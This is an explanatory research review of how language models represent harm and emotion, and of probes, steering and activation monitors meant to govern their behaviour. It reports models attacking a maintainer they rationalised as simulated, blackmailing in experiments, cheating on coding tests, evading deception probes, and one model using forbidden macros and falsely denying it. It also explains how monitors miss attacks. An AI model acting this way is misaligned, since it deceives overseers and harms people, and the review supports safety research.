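A model might call an attack harmful and carry it out anyway because its actions do not depend on its representation of harm at all. Or they might depend on it, but less than on finishing the task. It is also possible that the model does not represent the attack as harmful while it is working, and does so only when someone asks. These explanations make different predictions about what researchers would find inside the model during the attack:

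| Explanation | Reading on a harm probe | Effect of strengthening the harm direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | High | None |
| Outweighed | High | Attacks stop once it is strong enough |
| Judged differently in context | Low | Attacks become less common |

Mythos 5's steady attack rate might seem to favour the first explanation, since more evidence of harm made no difference. But an outweighed consideration can look the same. Suppose the probability of attacking is

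P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − h)))

where g is the pull towards finishing the task and h is the combined weight of the reasons against attacking. If g is 10 and h is 0, the model attacks 99.995% of the time. If evidence of harm raises h to 4, it still attacks 99.8% of the time, and a researcher who watched 25 runs would probably see 25 attacks. If a prohibition then raises h to 12, the rate drops to 12%, which is 3 in 25. These numbers are invented, but they show that evidence of harm could have a real influence on the model without producing a visible change in its behaviour.

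The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the third explanation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were merely careless, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on.

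Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have judged the attack harmful until the researchers asked for a judgement. If so, the failure was more like not stopping to think than acting against one's conscience.

However, the second and third explanations may overlap. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the goal of completing the task. If so, that goal changes what the model concludes about its target, rather than simply outweighing a judgement of harm. The researchers call their evidence for this cause indirect, partly because they do not know how developers trained the models.

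The answer would matter to a developer choosing a safeguard. A probe for harm could raise an alarm if the model represents the harm but doesn't use that representation, or gives it too little weight. If the model has concluded that its target is simulated, the same probe might detect nothing throughout the attack.

Anthropic could test this by replaying the incident while measuring a harm direction in Mythos 5's activations. A high reading would rule out the third explanation, and steering could then help to separate the other two. A low reading would be harder to interpret because, like Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for lasting emotional states, a harm probe built from short requests might fail on unfamiliar text such as hours of technical work. Before relying on a low reading, the researchers would need to show that the probe works on such text, using long tasks in which the model stops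 because of the harm it would cause.

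## Can training make a moral or emotional representation govern behaviour?

If a model can represent an action as harmful and still carry it out, developers could try to train it to act on that representation. Ordinary post-training sometimes has this effect. In the matched comparison of two Gemma models, for example, moral framing affected the verdict only in the post-trained version. Newer methods deliberately target the representations.

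### What ordinary post-training changes

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. For each moral foundation, they found the layer where the base model best separated moral posts from non-moral ones, then measured the separation at the same layer after post-training. The separation grew by 0.35 standard deviations for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it shrank for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34.

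The decreases are weaker evidence than the increases because the team picked the layer that worked best for the base model. A post-trained model that separates the posts equally well at another layer would seem to have got worse.

Moral distinctions became sharper and steering became easier in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral models, while in Qwen2.5-7B the distinctions became less sharp and steering became harder. Yu and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, so they did not test whether models with sharper distinctions also behave better. Comparing the safety records of Llama and Qwen would not settle this, because the two differ in too many other ways. A better test would be to post-train one base model in several ways and check whether the versions with sharper distinctions behave better.

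Post-training left Claude's emotional patterns mostly intact. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 the same prompts and measured the emotion vectors just before each reply. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The final version had higher readings for subdued emotions such as brooding, gloomy and reflective, and lower readings for playful, exuberant and spiteful.

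These changes were much the same on both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90), though somewhat larger on the challenging ones. Roughly, then,

final reading ≈ base reading + a fixed shift for each emotion

This resembles steering every conversation by the same amount more than teaching a model when an emotion is appropriate. The team used the same vectors for both versions, so they would have missed any change in the directions themselves.

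Claude's behaviour improved in some ways after post-training. When a user called it basically perfect, the base version said it was flattered, while the final version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The final version also liked unsafe and misaligned tasks less, although its other preferences had barely changed. But post-training changes many things at once, and nobody has shown that the emotional shift caused these improvements. Anthropic could test this by subtracting the shift from the final version and checking whether it again says it is flattered.

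### Training away distress

Post-training can also make a model's emotional behaviour worse. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. More than 70% of Gemma-3-27B's eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

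To find out where the frustration came from, the researchers had base and post-trained models continue the same neutral openings. Gemma's base model expressed high frustration in 2% of its continuations, and the post-trained version did in 6%. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. In this case, each pair had a calm reply and a frustrated one. The method minimises

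loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

where a is the change in the log-probability of the calm reply since training began, b is the same for the frustrated reply, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the calm reply gains on the frustrated one.

Training on only 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, cut the average share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including conversations unrelated to numbers. Scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

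Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies did not work, perhaps partly because some of the replies were not very calm. One that scored 0 for frustration told the user, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Imitation training teaches the model to produce such sentences, whereas preference optimisation trains it on the difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one.

The training keeps Gemma from becoming highly frustrated but does little to help it recover. When the researchers started the trained model's reply partway through a breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. The researchers also didn't test whether a calmer Gemma cheats or deceives less, and those behaviours are the main reason to care about desperation in the Claude experiments.

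### Adding a bad trait to keep it out

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. When a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that might make it malicious, they add the "evil" vector to the model's activations throughout training, then remove it afterwards. Surprisingly, this makes the model less evil than ordinary training on the same data would.

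A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the data fit best when the model's activation is at position t along the evil direction. The model starts at h, and the developer adds ε. If the loss is ½(h + ε − t)², training pushes h by an amount proportional to

t − h − ε

With t = 10 and h = 2, ordinary training pushes the model towards evil with a strength of 8. Adding a vector of strength 8 removes the push, because h plus the vector already equals t. Adding 12 reverses the push to −4, and training lowers h to −2. Once the developer removes the vector, the model is less evil than when it started.

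Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B and found that preventative steering reversed it. When they forced the push one way or the other, the model acquired more or less of the trait, as predicted. But removing the push along this direction only weakened the defence, so something else must also contribute.

Ordinary training on the most malicious data gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, compared with 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped. The method also worked on an already malicious model, whose score ended up 61 points lower than with further ordinary training.

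The steering defence can also block harmless lessons. One test used a version of the malicious data written entirely in capital letters. A selective defence should have blocked the malice but still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without the defence, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals, but with it only 50.8% was. Stronger steering stopped nearly all of the evil behaviour, but it also stopped the capitals.

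The side effects can even be larger than the intended effect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They then measured how often each model hallucinated and how often it complied with harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
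|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The models still hallucinated a great deal, but they refused far more harmful requests. Much of this increase may only restore refusals lost earlier, because training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and less desirable. Harmful compliance in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the three safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the Qwen models had become safer. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

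Preventative steering can stop a model from acquiring a bad trait, but it doesn't make a good concept, such as fairness, control what the model does.

### Training a model to reflect

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to that goal. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along a word's direction makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. The method averages this effect over a thousand prompts, so each direction reflects what the model is generally disposed to say. The researchers argue that models also use a small set of these directions to reason silently.

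Post-training can add a moral or emotional representation without giving it much influence over behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between aims such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and its answer was then forced to begin with the option it liked less. Right after the forced choice, the direction for "BUT" was much more active than in the base model, but Claude still argued for the forced option 88% of the time.

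The team's new technique, counterfactual reflection training, is meant to give ethical concepts more influence. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model only on its answers to the questions.

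Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test. In one, it played an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now had to report on its progress. In the other, it had a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead users. Scores ranged from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception. The researchers repeated both tests after removing the directions for ethical words, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active in training.

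| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, ethical directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, ethical directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the directions reduced the benefit of training from 0.18 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the training created an ethical representation and that the model's honesty came to depend on it. Removing the directions did not change the untrained model's score, so the removal does not make models dishonest in general.

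The hidden-instructions test supports this account much less. Removing the directions made both models more deceptive, but the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps including ethical concepts missing from the researchers' word list.

Even the better result does not show that the training enforces behaviour. The planted-bug test used only 27 transcripts, and neither test included an adversary looking for situations where the training fails.

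### Rewarding what a probe reads

Developers can also include a probe's reading in the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's claims using web search. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more common.

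The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but 48 of those percentage points came from corrections made while the model was running, including their effect on the text that followed. Without those corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. It made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not improved merely by saying less.

Using probes cost the team about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with their estimate of about $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction. This saving matters for moral behaviour, where checking each action is also slow and expensive. However, a fairness probe would depend on someone's contested judgements about what is fair, whereas web searches can settle many disputes about facts.

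### Could training teach concealment?

The main objection is that training might change the signal without changing the behaviour. A model punished for expressing desperation could stop expressing it and still cheat when desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They also worry that a model with no negative emotion representations might fail to respond to alarming situations.

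Because the Gemma experiment trained on emotional expression, the model might have learned only to hide its frustration. Soligo and colleagues found two signs that the change went deeper. Training only the last 20 layers did not work well, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If Gemma had learned only concealment, changes near the output might have been enough.

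They also measured emotion inside the model by checking how strongly its activations favoured about 1,200 emotion words. When they gave both versions the same frustrated conversation, anger in the original averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. In the retrained version, neither anger nor sadness averaged more than 0.2. Using the same text matters because a calmer conversation would have lowered the readings even without retraining.

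This measure is reasonable, since Hollowell found that emotion vectors in another Gemma model usually favour matching words, such as "anxiety" for nervousness. But the measure detects a tendency to write emotional words, and the training had made Gemma less likely to write them. The measure could therefore fall even if Gemma still represented its situation as desperate in some other way. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect and expect concealment to be a greater risk in more capable models.

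Training against a deception probe has produced both honesty and concealment. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code. The reward included a penalty whenever a probe detected deception. Some models stayed honest. Others still cheated but evaded the probe, either through changes in their activations or by writing justifications that it did not flag as deceptive.

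The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps to explain which of these the penalty encourages. If R is the reward for an answer and p is the probability that the model gives that answer, then

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log p] + E[∇R]

where E is an average over answers and ∇ is the rate of change as the model's weights change. The term with log p makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The ∇R term would shift the activations until the probe gave the same answer a better score. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train language models, leave out ∇R. The penalty therefore encourages answers that get past the probe, but does not directly encourage disguised activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations could still drift out of the probe's range during training, whether or not there was a penalty.

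Prasad and colleagues protected their probes from this drift by running them on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could affect the copy's activations only through that text, so it could fool the probes only by writing something misleading. Gemini found fewer hallucinations in the trained model's answers, which suggests that this was uncommon. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so both the probes and Gemini's check could have missed a false claim that Gemini mistook for a true one. The researchers say that more training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

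Taufeeque and colleagues found that a large enough penalty could produce honest models when combined with a strong restriction on how far the model could move from its original behaviour. Concealment is therefore a risk, but not inevitable. To tell whether a model has become honest or has learned to conceal, developers need evidence that was not used in training, such as whether the model's code works on new inputs.

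### Changing the pretraining data

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, in the text a model learns from. Claude seems to have learned its emotion representations from human writing, which includes many people who handle pressure badly. Developers could add more examples of characters who stay composed after a setback or recover from despair. The team thinks these examples might have more effect if some of the characters were AI assistants, or even Claude. They have not tested the proposal.

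Some indirect evidence suggests that documents can have this kind of influence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model fine-tuned on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. Before the model had any practice at cheating, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in its activations when it began to answer ordinary programming requests. They were almost absent from a comparison model. Documents about composure might have a similar effect, although this result concerns the model's representations and not its behaviour.

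The distress experiments suggest that good pretraining data would not be enough, because post-training could undo its benefits. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

A proper test would involve training models from scratch on two collections of text, an original and an edited version, that differ only in how characters respond to pressure. The edited passages would need to match the originals in topic, length and quality, since better writing alone might improve a model. All the models would then receive the same post-training.

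Each collection would also need several models, because two models trained on the same text can behave differently by chance. Suppose their cheating rates typically vary by 5 percentage points around the average. With n models per collection, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

5 × √(2/n)

With one model each, this is 7.1 points, so a real improvement of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise. With eight models each, it falls to 2.5 points, and the same improvement would probably be detectable.

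The researchers would have to measure the models' behaviour as well as their emotion readings, in situations unlike the added stories, and check that the calmer models still recognise emergencies. If the calmer models cheated less, the researchers could then steer them away from calm to test whether calm was the reason. If it was, the cheating should return. Little change would suggest that the models had learned something else from the stories, such as a rule against cheating.

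## Can reading these representations at run time prevent bad behaviour?

Developers can also monitor a model's activations while it runs and step in when a reading looks dangerous. This could help even if training has failed, but only if the warnings are accurate enough to act on and the response comes in time. Google and Anthropic already use probes to detect dangerous requests, and Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring emotion representations in a similar way.

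### From a reading to a prevented action

Suppose an AI agent is about to email a threat. To prevent this, a probe has to turn the agent's activations into a score, and software has to compare the score with a threshold. If the score is too high, something has to happen, such as blocking the email or holding it for a person to review. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision as

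alarm if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X holds the activations for every token, f is the probe, b is a constant, σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold.

Knowing how a model encodes a concept helps only with f. People choose the threshold based on how much they mind each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. A company that cared more about missed attacks could use the same probe with a lower threshold and block many more requests.

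How a system responds to a probe's warning is a matter of engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source tool that can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe can stop a request before the model produces its next token. An asynchronous probe adds no delay but only observes, so a harmful email, for example, may be sent before anyone sees the alarm. Operators also have to decide what happens when an inline probe takes too long. If they let the request continue, even a perfectly accurate probe won't stop the email. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a gentler response, steering the model towards a safe answer.

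In every case, the probe only provides a reading, and the safeguard around the model acts on it. If someone switched off the rule that acts on the alarm, the probe would give the same high reading and the agent would send the threat.

### Turning many readings into one score

A probe can produce a reading for every token, but the decision usually concerns a whole conversation. Averaging the readings can hide a short dangerous passage. If ten tokens score 10 and the other 99,990 score 0, the average is only 0.001.

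Taking the highest reading has the opposite problem. Suppose each harmless token has an independent 0.01% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

and in 100,000 tokens it is almost 100%. Neighbouring tokens have similar readings, so the real figures would be lower, but the problem is serious in practice. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long prompts, most of them filled with computer code. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks. One that used the highest readings caught every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

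The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. An emotion monitor would need a similar compromise between averaging and taking the maximum, because emotion vectors reflect the current text and desperation might appear in only a few sentences of a long session.

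### Harm probes in use

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared them with language models that read the same requests as text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
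| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a narrative | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Gemini 2.5 Flash is better in every case, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Combining the two gave a lower error rate than either alone. The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

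Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system for Claude that targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break it.

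The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes the 0.05% slightly differently, as the share of traffic flagged in a "shadow deployment". This normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Neither this figure nor the testers' result measures the share of real attacks the system catches.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Google's results only partly support this. The probe Google tested was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at catching known jailbreaks but missed twice as many attacks hidden in a narrative.

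Both systems protect against users who want dangerous help, and people decided in advance what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's rules, for example, allow help with chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. The results show that activation monitoring can work on a large scale, but not that a probe for cruelty or unfairness would work as well, or that a probe could catch a model misbehaving on its own initiative.

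### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a company monitors one million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its probe detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (about 0.9%) are correct. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about 105 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

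A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it catches 90% of the dangerous conversations that the first check passes on. The outcome then depends on how often it repeats the first check's mistakes:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check repeats 1% of the false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second check repeats 20% of the false alarms | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

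Two checks that work in different ways are more useful than two similar ones. Two desperation probes might both flag a sad story, while a text classifier might correctly classify it as fiction. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers pick up complementary signals, so combining them works better than either alone.

The second check also wrongly clears some dangerous conversations, so the system in this example misses about 14 instead of 5. The company could catch some of the 14 by lowering the first threshold, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to a closer look. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which did not use probes, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. At that rate, the second check would read about 100,000 of the million conversations, which is feasible for a model but not for a small team of people.

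A base rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. In a report covering its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic says that certain misaligned actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only the cases the monitoring found.

### Desperation and anger as warning signs

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring Claude for extreme activation of vectors such as "desperate" or "angry". An alarm could lead to closer checks on Claude's output, human review, or an attempt to calm the model's internal state. Permanent steering towards calm might make Claude more sycophantic all the time, and calming it only after an alarm would at least avoid that.

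Their blackmail experiments offer some support. The team ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each, and versions that led to more blackmail generally had higher "desperate" readings, even before Claude began to write. These early readings could give a valuable warning of a risky situation, but they are identical in all 50 runs of a version, so they can't identify the runs in which Claude will blackmail someone. Readings taken while Claude was writing also tended to be higher in the versions with more blackmail, but the team gives no detection or false-alarm rate for a monitor.

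An emotion probe might also detect what a reader of Claude's output would miss, since Claude can cheat without sounding desperate. In one programming task, the "desperate" reading rose as Claude's solutions kept failing and fell once Claude had passed the tests by cheating.

False alarms would be a serious problem, because strong readings often have innocent causes. The "desperate" vector became active during an ordinary coding session when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The "panicked" vector became active when Claude counted 21 customers in a document that listed 20. The "angry" vector was active when Claude refused to help design features that would exploit children, so a system that blocked replies whenever this vector was active could block good behaviour such as this refusal.

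A monitor may also detect someone else's emotion rather than Claude's. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" score rose sharply when Claude read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep his affair secret. A monitor could check only the text Claude writes, but if Claude were writing fiction about a bankrupt shopkeeper, the score would rise there too.

Misconduct can also happen without the emotion that the monitor is looking for, as in the confident blackmail that followed when the team reduced Claude's nervousness. Developers could monitor more emotions, but each new alarm adds false ones. If ten alarms each had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one would go off in

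1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of harmless conversations. With all 171 emotions, the figure would be 82%. Many emotion vectors overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but monitoring everything is clearly not a solution.

A better design might consider both the emotion reading and the action the model is about to take. It could ignore high desperation when the model is writing a short story, but trigger a review when the same reading appears just before an agent deletes files or sends an email. Developers would still need to test whether using the emotion reading improves on checking the action alone.

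### Using probes before release

Developers can also use these readings to study a model before releasing it, when they have more time to investigate each alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes emotion probes in its welfare assessment. The card's alignment assessment covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, the training monitor flagged transcripts in which sparse autoencoder patterns reached the 99th percentile of activation. The flagged transcripts included cases of strategic manipulation and bypassing security. In one example, a pattern associated with guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

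A 99th-percentile cut-off helps people decide what to read first, but 1% of readings will exceed it even if the model has done nothing wrong, so people still have to examine the transcripts. They can do this without delaying a user's request, so false alarms do less harm than they would at run time.

### Models that pass every check

A model can pass both behavioural tests and probe checks yet still be easy to push into harmful behaviour. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, call this the "audit gap". They created this gap deliberately by training versions of three small open models that refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. A probe that distinguished refusals from harmful answers worked almost perfectly on both the original and retrained models and gave no sign that anything had changed.

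The researchers then made small changes to the models' activations, chosen to produce harmful answers. The new versions complied with 54–86% of harmful requests, compared with 3–48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size never raised compliance above 12%. The new versions also lost their safety training faster when trained on harmful examples.

The probe correctly recognised that the models were refusing, but its reading could not show how easily they could be made to comply. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors disturb a model's internal state as well as observe it.

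Ordinary users of a hosted model can't change its activations, so the gap matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Someone with the weights could also remove a run-time monitor. The study proves that models with this gap can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### Describing activations in words

All the probes so far look for something that a researcher chose in advance. Natural language autoencoders take a more open-ended approach. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average of

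‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Leaving out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training encourages informative descriptions. The descriptions in the study preserved enough information to account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model began to write in it, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts were in English but the replies were still in the original language. A preset list of dangerous concepts to monitor would be unlikely to include the belief that the user is Russian.

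The method also revealed signs of deception in Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code saying that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about this.

The researchers also used the method to find out when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate for ordinary sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result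 just above 5% is weak evidence. The measured awareness also tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which is stronger evidence.

These descriptions can also contain false statements, such as one that named a historical source absent from the text the model was reading. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't directly check claims about what the model believes.

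Natural language autoencoders reduce reliance on a chosen list of concepts. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find this hidden motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which have a fixed set of patterns, did not reliably help.

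However, someone still has to choose a concept before measuring how often it occurs or setting an alarm for it. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to define what counted as awareness and build a grader to look for it. They also warn that a model may encode some information in a form it cannot put into words.

The method takes too much computation for most run-time monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 1,000-token reply would require about 500,000. Developers could instead use the descriptions during an audit to decide what to monitor, then train a probe that can check every conversation with little computation. For instance, if an audit found a model planning to mislead a grader, they could train a probe to detect such plans. As with any probe, they would then have to measure how often it missed real cases and raised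 false alarms.
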